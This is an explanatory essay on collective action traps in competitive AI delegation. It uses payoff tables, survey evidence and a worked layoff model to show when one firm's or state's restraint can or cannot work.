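# Collective action traps in competitive AI delegation and the limits of single-actor remedies

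## What a collective action trap in AI delegation is

Competitive delegation means handing tasks or decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) because rivals do so or are expected to. A company might replace call-centre staff with a chatbot, for example, or a state might give software a larger role in its defence. Sometimes this produces a collective action trap, in which each actor does best by delegating, though all would prefer that everyone hold back. Economists and philosophers have long studied such traps in pollution and the overgrazing of common land, and AI researchers have borrowed their tools.

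The Los Angeles Times reports in *Thousands of customer service workers face the axe as AI takes over* (2026) that Brink's Home Security, an alarm company, used AI to cut its call volume by about two-thirds and shrank its call-centre workforce from about 800 people to 400, mostly through transfers and natural departures. A hypothetical competitor of the same size still employs 800 agents. Its managers believe that people handle a frightened customer better than software does, and they would be content if every alarm company kept its agents. But Brink's can spend the wages it saves on lower prices or more advertising, and the competitor begins to lose customers.

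A payoff is what an outcome is worth to an actor, counting everything the actor cares about (profit, in this example). An externality is a harm or benefit to others that the actor doesn't take into account. For example, agents who lose their jobs spend less at other businesses, which barely affects the company that dismissed them. If delegating gives the competitor its highest payoff whatever Brink's does, delegating is its dominant strategy. An action is incentive-compatible when it serves the actor's own interest, given what others will do, and keeping 800 agents no longer meets that condition.

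Suppose an adviser still urges the competitor to keep its human agents so that people with alarms can continue to reach a person. The advice rests on a theory of change, the stated chain of steps from a recommendation to its intended result. Here the competitor keeps its agents, its costs stay above those of Brink's, and human service survives across the industry. But the last step does not follow from the second. The adviser has proposed a single-actor remedy, a recommendation that works only if one firm or state holds back while its rivals remain free not to.

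### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, represents such a case as a table. Alarm companies A and B can each hold back (keep their agents) or delegate (replace them). The table shows invented yearly profits in millions of dollars, with A's profit first in each cell.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
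| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| **A delegates** | 12, 2 | 6, 6 |

A earns more by delegating whatever B does. If B holds back, A earns 12 instead of 10, and if B delegates, A earns 6 instead of 2. The same is true for B, so both delegate and each earns 6, when each could have earned 10 if both had held back. The figures assume that automation wins customers only from a rival that has not yet automated. Once both companies have automated, competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices, and poorer service leads some customers to give up alarms altogether.

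A prisoner's dilemma is any game in which not cooperating is dominant for each player, yet all end up worse off than if all had cooperated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. A can work out its best choice from its own four possible profits, without guessing what B will do or knowing B's profits.

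Now suppose customers who dislike chatbots can easily switch, so a company that automates alone earns 8 instead of 12, while the other numbers stay the same.

**Assurance game**

| | B holds back | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 2, 8 |
| **A delegates** | 8, 2 | 6, 6 |

In an assurance game, each player prefers to hold back if confident that the others will. The game is also called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone (Wikipedia, *Stag hunt*). Two outcomes are stable, one where both companies hold back and one where both delegate, because in each case neither company gains by switching alone. Mutual suspicion can keep both companies delegating indefinitely.

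Promises to hold back can work in an assurance game, where a company that expects its rival to hold back earns most by doing the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, that company would earn most by breaking its promise, so promises can't solve the problem. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) find in *The AI Layoff Trap* that automation is a dominant strategy in their model of competing employers, and conclude that communication among the firms would not solve the problem.

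### From Olson to AI safety

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson challenged the assumption that people with a common interest will act together to further it. Someone who can enjoy a shared good without contributing has a reason to free-ride, or rely on others to provide it. The problem worsens as the group grows. Two companies can watch each other, but in a larger group each contribution makes less difference to the result and fewer people notice when one is missing. Olson allowed for exceptions. One member may gain enough from the good to make providing it alone worthwhile, or the group may offer a private reward for contributing.

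David Hume described the difficulty two centuries earlier, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand can't because each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. Two alarm companies that share a town are like the two neighbours, while one call centre among thousands is like one of the thousand.

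Large numbers do not always make free-riding dominant. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a person who may avoid paying for police when millions of others pay, but would join a local patrol if there were no police at all. Delegation could work similarly. If almost every alarm company has automated, the last one with human agents might attract all the customers who want them, which would make it profitable not to automate.

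In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, applied this reasoning to AI companies' investment in safety. Suppose several companies are racing to develop a similar system, and coming first is worth more than coming second. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, which gives the others a reason to cut testing too. They may all end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous products. The paper attributes the rarity of such races in industries such as pharmaceuticals to regulation, liability law and market forces, which make companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

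Their condition for cooperation shows exactly what separates the two tables. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will hold back. Let *a* be A's payoff if both hold back, *b* its payoff if it holds back alone, *c* its payoff if it delegates alone, and *d* its payoff if both delegate. Holding back is rational for A when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

With the assurance-game figures, A should hold back if *p* is above two-thirds. With the prisoner's-dilemma figures, *p* would have to be above 2, which is impossible for a probability. More trust therefore helps in the assurance game, but it doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma unless somebody changes the payoffs.

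Askell and colleagues derive from this inequality five factors that favor cooperation: greater trust (*p*), a larger gain from mutual restraint (*a*), a smaller loss for whoever holds back alone (*b*), a smaller gain from defecting alone (*c*), and a worse result when everyone defects (*d*). Reducing the loss from holding back alone can matter a good deal. If an arrangement raised the lone restrainer's profit in the assurance game from 2 to 5, the trust that A needs would fall from two-thirds to one-third.

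They also loosened an older definition by the philosopher Jon Elster, who required that defecting be better for each actor regardless of what others do. They require only that it be better given what each actor expects others to do. Under their definition, an assurance game among distrustful companies is also a collective action problem. The word "trap" covers both tables, so anyone who identifies a trap still has to find out which game the actors are playing.

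Several assumptions limit the analysis. It assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, though it acknowledges evidence that late movers often do better. It also treats cooperation as all or nothing and mostly looks at a single round, although companies usually compete repeatedly. Repetition helps because the prospect of retaliation lowers the value of cheating, and it can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma behave more like an assurance game. Some traps are also not worth escaping. A price war traps sellers but benefits buyers, which is one reason antitrust law forbids sellers to end it by agreement. Even in the alarm example, customers who care more about price than conversation might be glad that both companies automated.

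### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis of competitive pressure from a single industry to society as a whole. The paper first argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, in its view, is that these systems have never been able to run without people.

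Companies need workers, and the wages they pay make those workers customers whose wishes are worth meeting. Labour receives around 60% of US gross domestic product, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can withhold cooperation. When a government lives on oil revenue, its citizens can have less leverage because it does not depend on their taxes. Culture depends on people more loosely. Ideas spread through human minds, and a belief that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear along with them.

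AI that can do most human work would remove the need for people to do it, and competition gives companies and states a motive to hand that work over. A company that insists on close human oversight decides more slowly and spends more than one that does not. A state that relies on people for defence or economic development risks losing ground to a state that relies on machines. In culture, the pressure comes more from networks than from rivals. As more conversation and entertainment goes through AI, people who avoid it lose more contact with others. All of this can happen without anyone wanting the overall result, even if each AI system does just what its owner asked.

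One actor's refusal does little against this, because people are protected by the whole system's dependence on them. The alarm company that keeps its 800 agents preserves their wages but does not change labour's share of national income, and if customers leave for cheaper rivals, it will not keep the agents for long. A state can preserve more, since its government would still depend on its citizens. Yet Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries forgo the gains from AI, the states whose people have lost the most influence may have the most powerful economies.

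This argument relies on a mechanism and historical analogy. It doesn't estimate how strong the pressure is in a given industry or how quickly human influence would decline, and it depends heavily on the premise that AI, unlike earlier machines, will replace human thinking in nearly all fields. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes disagreement about how serious the problem is.

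A collective action trap also requires that the competitors themselves would prefer general restraint, which may not be true here. The encyclopedia entry on free riding makes a parallel point about climate change. Nations that persist through time may all lose from unrestricted emissions, but the old and rich people alive today pass most of the harm on to others and are not worse off for having emitted. Company owners could be in the same position. If they collect the profits from delegation while later generations bear the loss of influence, they have no shared interest in stopping and would gain nothing from an agreement to stop. Kulveit et al. expect the loss to reach humanity as a whole eventually, but it may not reach the people now making the decisions, or not soon enough to matter to them.

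### Unwilling to hold back, or unable to

The same paper predicts that people who keep humans in their roles won't survive the competition: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." This is much stronger than saying that resisting puts them at a disadvantage. Writers on competition easily move from saying that an actor would rather not hold back to saying that it could not survive holding back.

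The payoff tables support only the weaker claim. In the prisoner's dilemma, A prefers not to hold back because 12 is more than 10 and 6 is more than 2. Whether A could survive on 2 depends on the lowest profit at which its owners would keep it open, which the table doesn't give. If that minimum is 1, A can hold back for years at a lower profit, but if it is 4, A closes. In the first case, an adviser can reasonably ask A to accept the loss, and its owners can reasonably decline. In the second, asking is futile unless someone first changes A's circumstances. Time also matters. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argues that economic and military competition constrains outcomes on a large scale even where each actor is free to make uncompetitive choices for a while.

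Customer support shows how far the pressure companies feel to adopt AI can exceed their need to. Gartner, a research and advisory company, surveyed 321 customer service leaders in September and October 2025. *Blending human strengths with AI intelligence key for customer service* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that 91% of them were under pressure from executives to implement AI, and that more than 80% of organisations expected to reduce their number of agents within 18 months. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a later Gartner survey of 275 leaders, in which only 21% said their organisations had cut agents because of AI. The average cut was 16.7% of the workforce over the previous 18 months. Seven per cent of the leaders said their organisations had already rehired people after earlier reductions, and 11% said theirs planned to.

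Most of these organisations had not made the cuts that many had expected, yet they were still in business to answer the survey. This counts against any general claim that a company must cut its agents quickly to survive. It does not prove that restraint is safe, because companies that had already failed could not reply, 45% of the leaders reported a hiring freeze, and a company can delegate a great deal to AI without dismissing anyone. The 91% figure also measures pressure from executives, and that pressure reflects competitive delegation only when they are responding to rivals. They may instead feel pressed to show that they are embracing the technology, as the Los Angeles Times reported.

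## How to tell whether an actor is trapped

A company that delegates because its rivals do may be trapped, or it may be making a sound business decision or a mistake. An adviser can distinguish these possibilities by asking whether delegating benefits the company regardless of what rivals do, whether the gain is real, who bears the loss, and whether the company could absorb the cost of holding back. Each question requires different evidence and is easy to answer wrongly.

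### Does delegating pay whatever rivals do?

Suppose two companies each earn 4 if both hold back and 2 if both delegate. A company that holds back alone earns 0, and one that delegates alone earns 3. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back earns 4*p* on average and delegating earns *p* + 2. As in the alarm companies' assurance game, holding back earns more when *p* is above two-thirds.

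If a lone delegator earned 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. An adviser therefore needs to know whether a company earns more by delegating while its rivals hold back than it does when nobody delegates.

This evidence is hard to find once delegation has become common. A manager may warn that customers would leave if the company went back to human agents. The manager is comparing the 0 that a company earns by holding back alone with the 2 that it earns when everyone delegates, and those payoffs are the same in both games. The warning may therefore be accurate without showing that delegating is a dominant strategy. Better evidence comes from the period before rivals adopted the technology, or from places where law or custom still keeps them from using it. Companies that rushed to delegate before anyone else in those settings were probably in a prisoner's dilemma, while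 companies that moved only after a rival did were more likely in an assurance game. Analysts of the AI race between the United States and China disagree about which of these games the two countries are in.

The number of rivals matters too. Suppose the payoffs stay the same, but the company earns 4 only if every rival also holds back, and a single delegating rival reduces that to 0. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all hold back is the product of their separate chances. With two rivals, each must be about 82% likely to hold back before restraint is the better choice. With five the figure is 92%, and with ten it is 96%. These figures overstate the difficulty, because real rivals watch one another and one small defector seldom takes every customer. Still, a level of trust that is enough for two companies may be far too low for ten.

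The payoffs can also shift as more people delegate. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models users who each gain a fixed amount for every additional person who adopts the same AI tools. Output quality may improve at first, but it declines beyond a critical number of users because errors spread and people lose the ability to catch them. Each user still does best by delegating, even after the collective result has begun to worsen. This conclusion depends on quality declining in this way. If it does, an adviser who studied only early adopters would find that delegation benefited everyone and miss the later trap.

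### When an argument assumes dominance

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, sets out five conditions for a trap that resists the usual remedies:

1. Several actors make independent decisions.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
4. Every actor would prefer universal restraint to a universal contest.
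5. Something prevents enforcement, such as the lack of a central authority or the difficulty of checking compliance.

Dasdan proves that when all five conditions hold, a universal contest is the only stable outcome. This result depends mostly on the dominance condition, since actors who always do better by seeking an advantage will all seek one. Dasdan acknowledges that without dominance, universal restraint can be stable. The checklist is useful to an adviser only if someone establishes that the third condition holds.

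This is easy to miss, even in the paper's own examples. Dasdan counts bank runs as satisfying all five conditions, but describes a depositor who benefits from withdrawing "if others might withdraw". A depositor who is confident that everyone else will stay has no reason to withdraw, so a bank run is an assurance game. Deposit insurance helps by giving depositors that confidence.

Dasdan provides a formula for competition between employers. In this example, two equal companies divide a market worth 100 in proportion to their output and pay their workers from their shares. A new technology doubles output per hour. Each company can halve its working hours and produce as much as before, or keep its hours and produce twice as much. The table applies the formula to two invented labour bills and shows what a company has left after paying its workers.

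| Labour bill at full hours | Both shorten hours | Company expands alone | Company shortens hours alone | Both expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 23.3 | 30.0 |
| 40 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 10.0 |

With a labour bill of 20, the company earns more by expanding whatever the other does, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. With a bill of 40, it earns more by shortening hours whatever the other does, because the extra sales don't cover the extra labour. The break-even bill is 33.3. Dasdan assumes that companies' bills are below the break-even point, and supports this with evidence that manufacturers historically responded to higher productivity by expanding. But manufacturers would also have expanded in an assurance game if each expected the others to, so the history doesn't show which game they were playing.

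Dasdan reasons that if rivals hold back, an AI developer that accelerates gains a first-mover advantage and may capture the whole market. If rivals accelerate, a developer that holds back becomes obsolete. Dasdan leaves putting numbers on these payoffs to future work, because it would require modelling catastrophes and how much actors care about the distant future.

The omission matters because another part of the paper suggests the opposite. Dasdan argues that even a likely winner of a race would prefer universal restraint, because the winner would probably deploy an unsafe system before learning to control it, which makes the expected value of winning "negative even for the victor". If that is right, a developer whose rivals have all agreed to hold back should do the same, since this would preserve its position and reduce the danger. The developer would be in an assurance game if accelerating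 were still the better choice when rivals are racing, which it could be because the developer would face much of the danger regardless.

Dasdan could reply that developers discount the danger. According to the paper, the trap would then persist in a milder form, as a wasteful contest for talent and computing power. This is plausible, but dominance then depends on what developers believe about the risk. Dasdan assumes dominance in the AI case without proving it. The paper's numerical index of severity adds no independent support, because Dasdan assigns the ratings that go into it. The index is 3,981 for advanced AI and 1,000 for climate change, about four times as high, although the abstract describes the difference as "orders-of-magnitude".

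### Is the gain real or only believed?

If a company's managers wrongly think that AI is helping its rivals pull ahead, the company can hold back without losing anything. A single-actor remedy works in this case, so an adviser should recommend restraint to the company directly.

Fear of falling behind is much easier to document than the gain from adopting AI, and the Gartner surveys recorded far more pressure to adopt it than actual job cuts. Measured returns vary widely depending on what researchers count. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. A manager who measured AI's advantage by the amount of code produced would get a figure several times larger than a manager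 who counted releases.

The lack of a boost in downloads has at least two possible explanations. The additional releases may have contained little that customers wanted, in which case a company could have skipped the tools and lost few customers. Or each company's better software may have attracted customers from the others, leaving total downloads unchanged. The second explanation would fit a trap, since every company would have to keep up just to hold its share. To tell the two apart, a researcher would compare the sales and profits of companies that adopted the tools with those of similar companies that didn't. The comparison should include costs, because a company that writes the same software with fewer programmers gains even if it attracts no new customers. It should also cover a long enough period, because a company may spend a year reorganising its work before it profits from a new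 tool, and a study that stops after six months would find a loss.

The usual warning sign is that the case for delegating consists entirely of forecasts and activity measures, such as hours saved or the share of staff who use a tool. However, holding back can become expensive because people believe it will be. If investors mark down the shares of any company without an AI programme, a company that holds back loses value whether or not the AI works, and it needs to persuade its investors before it can safely stop.

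Expert opinion is another form of belief. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated those within their own expertise. One was "competitive dynamics", defined as a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Its mean severity was 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of the 24. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, meaning harm on the scale of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

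Saeri and colleagues say their results are consistent with a collective action problem, in which a developer that slows down bears the loss itself while society gets the benefit. However, their survey asked about harm, and a race can be very harmful without being a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers who distrust each other would race just as hard in an assurance game. The survey is good evidence that informed people worry about competition, but an adviser can't use it to work out what a particular developer would gain by holding back.

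When the experts imagined governments and organisations making practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce risks, they lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics to 7%, one of the largest falls for any risk. This may mean they consider the problem unusually tractable. The researchers caution that a risk with a high starting estimate also has more room to fall, and that different experts may have imagined different policies. The scenario involves action by many organisations at once, so it doesn't show whether one developer's restraint would help.

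### Who bears the loss?

Delegation can harm people without trapping the companies that delegate. For example, software that sets prices automatically became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no record of which stations adopted it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in pricing behaviour. They found that margins rose after adoption, but only where a station had competitors. In local markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted.

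Stations that delegated their pricing earned higher margins only when their competitors delegated too, so these companies prefer universal delegation to universal restraint. Proposing that they all go back to setting prices by hand would be pointless, since they would earn less. Drivers bear the loss but have no say in how stations set prices, so the remedy has to come from someone who represents them. Adoption is inferred from the prices themselves, so some stations may be in the wrong group, but that doesn't change what an adviser should look for. If all the competitors are better off than before they delegated, they are not trapped, however bad the result is for everyone else.

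Delegation may even benefit others. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes negotiation games in which people could use AI as an adviser, as a coach or as a delegate that negotiated for them. People who used the delegate gained slightly, though the evidence for this was weak. Proposals that people made by hand created a joint surplus of 3.110 in games where the delegate was available, against 2.678 with the adviser and 2.746 with the coach. Delegation apparently helped people who were not delegating at the time. Use of the delegate was voluntary, however, so the difference may partly reflect which proposals people chose to handle themselves. If the effect is real, refraining from delegation would have left these groups worse off, and their problem would be too little delegation.

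Competitors often bear only part of the loss, and others bear the rest. In the Delphi study, experts rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk on a five-point scale. The median rating for AI users and affected members of the public was 4 or 5 for nearly all risks. For AI developers it was typically 3 or 4, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to liability, reputational damage and regulation. Providers of computing infrastructure were rated 2 for most risks. If the experts are right, developers have some interest in general restraint, but less than the public does, and infrastructure providers have even less. An agreement that developers would accept may therefore be weaker than the one the public needs.

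To answer this question for a particular industry, an adviser has to list everyone affected and estimate each group's position before and after delegation became general. The adviser can easily mistake a loss to workers or customers for a loss to the company. Dasdan's model of working hours has this problem. In the model, companies prefer universal restraint because shorter hours reduce their labour bills, and workers prefer it because they gain leisure without losing income. But if workers' income stays the same, companies save only the part of the labour bill that isn't pay. Unless that saving is substantial, companies have little reason to agree to shorter hours, even though workers still want them.

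### Could the actor absorb the cost?

Whether a company can survive restraint depends largely on its margins. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 million and costs of $90 million, and its rivals' automation forces it to cut prices by 4%. If it keeps its customers, its profit falls from $10 million to $6 million, but it survives. A competitor with the same revenue but costs of $97 million would go from a profit of $3 million to a loss of $1 million, and could hold back only until its savings ran out.

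The relevant evidence includes profit margins, cash reserves, how quickly customers switch, and how much of the business is exposed to rivals that delegate. The size of a company's lead also matters if it is developing new technology. A company that is nine months ahead could spend three months on extra testing and still finish first, if it has judged its lead correctly. Dasdan warns against relying on such a lead, noting that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading systems in early 2025 with far less computing power than people had thought necessary.

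A large actor bears more of the harm it causes. Suppose that delegating earns a company 5 but damages its industry by 10, perhaps by destroying customers' trust. A company with 10% of the market bears 1 of the damage and still gains 4 overall. A company with 60% bears 6, so it would do better not to delegate, even if no other company holds back. Olson allowed for this exception.

Dasdan's paper distinguishes companies that would lose substantial market share by holding back from those that would fall behind permanently, and reserves its most extreme rating for future AI that could give one developer a lasting advantage. It rates present competition in AI lower because several developers have survived despite gaps in their systems' capabilities. Some developers have also paused work unilaterally, which suggests they could bear at least a short delay. But high margins don't prove that a company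 can afford to hold back, because fixed commitments, such as long leases on data centres, may leave it with little money to spare.

### Measuring a trap

It is easier to make up the numbers in a payoff table than to measure them. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) found a way to measure some of them for social media, which many people say they use only because everyone else does. They ran an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students who faced real financial stakes.

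The students first stated how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. The researchers said they would later draw a dollar amount at random and offer it to students whose answers suggested they would accept, so a student who exaggerated risked missing an offer worth taking. Students then answered the same question on the understanding that the other participants at their university would also be asked to deactivate, and that some presumably would. Finally, they stated how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at their university to deactivate together. The average amounts below come from Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), *Product market traps in social media*, a later summary for policymakers.

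| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users would need to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users would need to quit when others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Users and non-users would pay for everyone to quit | $43 | $9 |

The first row shows that the average TikTok user would have to be paid $55 a month to stop using it while others continued. That amount doesn't measure TikTok's overall value to the user, because it compares using the app with being left out. The average user would pay $24 for nobody on campus, themselves included, to use it. Demanding money to stop alone but offering money for everyone to stop is the sign of a trap. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. By comparison, only 5% said they would prefer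 a world without Maps, an app with no social side.

The averages don't show how much users disagreed. About 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone to quit, compared with 46% of Instagram users. The experiment therefore found a trap for many users, but for the rest, making everyone quit would be an unwelcome restriction. The wording of the question also matters. When the researchers asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, well below the share who would pay for a four-week break on their own campus. For Instagram, 57% preferred a world without it, more than the 46% who would pay.

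The students were adults at American universities, and older people or children may feel differently. Some of the researchers also founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in the idea that people want such breaks. For an earlier draft of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the researchers used a simpler survey to look for traps involving other products. Among people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex, 44% said they would prefer a world without those brands. Among iPhone owners, 91% wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. Surveys of this kind cost little to run, but people can answer them without giving anything up.

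Nobody seems to have published the full set of questions for AI tools. *What is Generative AI Worth?* comes closest. It estimates how much money American adults would accept to give up chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, and the median rose from $3.40 to $11.40, so a fairly small number of people account for most of the value. Across all users, these amounts imply an annual benefit of $172 billion. But they correspond to the first row of the social media table. A student who asks for $124.50 to give up a chatbot might enjoy using it, or might dread competing against classmates who still have one. If dread explains much of the total, the benefit is smaller than $172 billion and could even be negative. To find out, researchers would have to ask people about everyone giving up chatbots together.

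A researcher could adapt the same questions for companies by asking managers, separately and in confidence, what payment they would need to stop using AI for some task while their rivals continued, and then what they would pay for every company in the industry to stop. In the alarm industry described earlier, a company earns $6 million a year when both companies delegate and $2 million when it holds back alone, so it would need at least $4 million a year to hold back alone. It would pay up to $4 million a year for both to hold back, since each would then earn $10 million.

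Those answers would show that there is a trap, but not whether it is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because the alarm companies' payoff tables for both games produce the same two amounts. To tell the games apart, we can ask how much the company would need to be paid to hold back if its rival had already done so. In the prisoner's dilemma it would need $2 million, because delegating alone earns $12 million and mutual restraint earns $10 million. In the assurance game it would need nothing, because delegating alone earns only $8 million. The students answered a similar question about quitting when others are asked to quit. They still wanted $39 to leave TikTok, which suggests that the average user would not have followed if only some others had left. It doesn't show what they would have done if everyone else had left.

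An actor's loss from stopping alone can also be a poor guide to its loss if everyone stopped. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* reports that people's valuations of other social apps rose more when TikTok disappeared for everyone than when one person gave it up, presumably because their friends moved to the other apps as well. Similarly, a lone alarm company that keeps its human agents may struggle to recruit experienced people once the rest of the industry has stopped training them, whereas an industry that jointly held back from using AI could keep its pool of trained staff. Managers asked about joint restraint would have to imagine conditions that no longer exist, and they might also slant their answers if they thought a regulator would read them. Researchers can reduce this slant by attaching real payments to the answers, as the social media experiment did, but paying an entire industry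 to stop using AI for a month would cost far more than paying students to leave TikTok.

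## What holding back alone costs: a worked model

Nobody seems to have asked companies those payment questions, so for now any estimate of what restraint would cost them has to come from theory. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas base their layoff model on the fact that workers are also customers. A company that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings on wages. Those workers then spend less, but they bought from many companies, so rivals bear most of the lost sales.

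### From one task to a formula

The model describes a sector of identical companies, each with the same number of tasks, and assumes that a worker and an AI system do any task equally well. The values below come from the paper's illustrations and do not describe any particular industry.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of companies | 7 |
| *w* | Wage for one task | 1 |
| *c* | Cost of having AI do the task | 0.3 |
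| *s* = *w* − *c* | Saving from automating the task | 0.7 |
| *k* | How steeply the cost of fitting AI into the work rises | 1 |
| *λ* | Share of their income that workers spend on the sector's products | 0.5 |
| *η* | Share of the lost wage that a laid-off worker recovers | 0.3 |
| *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w* | Sales the sector loses for each automated task | 0.35 |
| *α* | Share of its tasks that a company automates | The company's choice |

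A company automates its easiest tasks first. Fitting AI to the next task costs *kα*, where *α* is the share of tasks already automated. This cost is 0.1 at 10% automation and 0.6 at 60%. A laid-off worker recovers 0.3 of the old wage through a new job or public support and loses the other 0.7. The worker would have spent half of that lost income in the sector, so each automated task reduces the sector's sales by 0.35. Owners spend none of their profits in the sector, and outside customers spend a fixed amount there.

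The companies make equal quantities and sell at a single price, so each receives one-seventh of all spending. When one of them automates another task, it loses *ℓ*/*N*, or 0.05, of its own revenue, and its six rivals lose the remaining 0.30. Its profit per task-position (one task that either a worker or AI fills), measured against a sector in which nobody automates, is

*sα* − *ℓᾱ* − *kα*²/2,

where *ᾱ* is the average share automated across all seven companies. The terms are the wages saved, the company's part of the sector's lost sales, and the total cost of fitting AI into the work.

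The company keeps automating until the saving on the next task only just covers the cost of fitting AI to it plus the company's own lost sales, which happens when *s* = *kα* + *ℓ*/*N*. Each company therefore automates

(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* = (0.7 − 0.05)/1 = 65% of its tasks.

If the companies chose one rate for everybody to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole of the lost sales, and the best joint rate would be

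(*s* − *ℓ*)/*k* = (0.7 − 0.35)/1 = 35%.

If a formula gives less than zero, the company automates nothing, and if it gives more than 100%, the company automates everything.

Automating the task at the halfway mark saves the company 0.70 and costs 0.50 to arrange. The company also loses 0.05 in sales, so it comes out 0.15 ahead. But the sector as a whole loses 0.35 in sales, which leaves the seven companies together 0.15 behind. Automating any task between the 35% and 65% marks likewise benefits the company that does it but leaves the seven worse off overall.

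### The price of restraint

Suppose one company stops automating at 35% while its rivals continue to 65%. The table shows the company's profit per task-position relative to no automation, computed here from the paper's profit equation.

| | Rivals automate 35% | Rivals automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| **Company automates 35%** | +0.061 | −0.029 |
| **Company automates 65%** | +0.106 | +0.016 |

Holding back costs the company 0.045 in either column. For a company with 1,000 positions at $50,000 a year, that is $2.25 million a year to keep 300 more people employed, or $7,500 per job.

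Holding back costs the company the same amount whatever its rivals do. Their layoffs take a fixed amount off its revenue, and it can't get that back by automating less. Even if its managers predicted the lost sales exactly, the company would still earn most at 65%. The companies are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement that leaves some companies out closes only part of the gap. Of the policies Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare, only a tax on automation closes all of it.

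Workers lose as well. Their combined income falls to about 55% of its original level when every company automates 65% of its tasks, and to about 76% when every company stops at 35%.

In this model, a lone company's restraint protects the jobs of its 300 workers but does not stop the sector from automating. The company's rivals do not automate more in response, so the sector's average automation rate falls from 65% to about 61%. Its workers' spending also raises the rivals' combined profit by 0.09 per task-position, twice what the company gives up.

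Holding back a little also costs much less per job than holding back a lot, because the last tasks a company automates add little profit. The cost grows with the square of the distance from 65%. Stopping at 60% would cost the same company about $62,500 a year, or $1,250 for each of the 50 jobs it keeps. Refusing to automate at all would cost about $10.6 million, or $16,250 for each of 650 jobs. An adviser can therefore save more jobs for the same money by asking companies to give up their least profitable automation than by asking one not to automate at all.

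Whether a company can afford to hold back alone depends on its margins. A company that earned 0.90 per task-position before anyone automated would earn about 5% less if it alone stopped at 35% than if it kept up with its rivals.

Holding back costs more if AI also increases output. Suppose each automated task yields 20% more than a worker would produce, and companies share the sector's revenue in proportion to output. A company that stops at 35% then loses market share to rivals at 65%. For the company that started with a profit of 0.90, the cost of holding back rises from 0.045 to about 0.12. Every company automates to gain market share, but shares don't change when all of them automate equally. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that better AI widens the gap between what companies do and what would be most profitable for them jointly.

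### How the number of competitors matters

A company with no competitors bears the full loss of sales that its automation causes, so it automates 35% of its tasks, which equals the best joint rate. With each additional competitor, more of that loss falls on other companies, and each company has less reason to stop automating. The next table uses the same equation and changes only the number of companies.

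| Companies | Rate each chooses | Profit when all choose it | Cost of stopping at 35% alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +0.061 | 0 |
| 2 | 52.5% | +0.046 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 65% | +0.016 | 0.045 |
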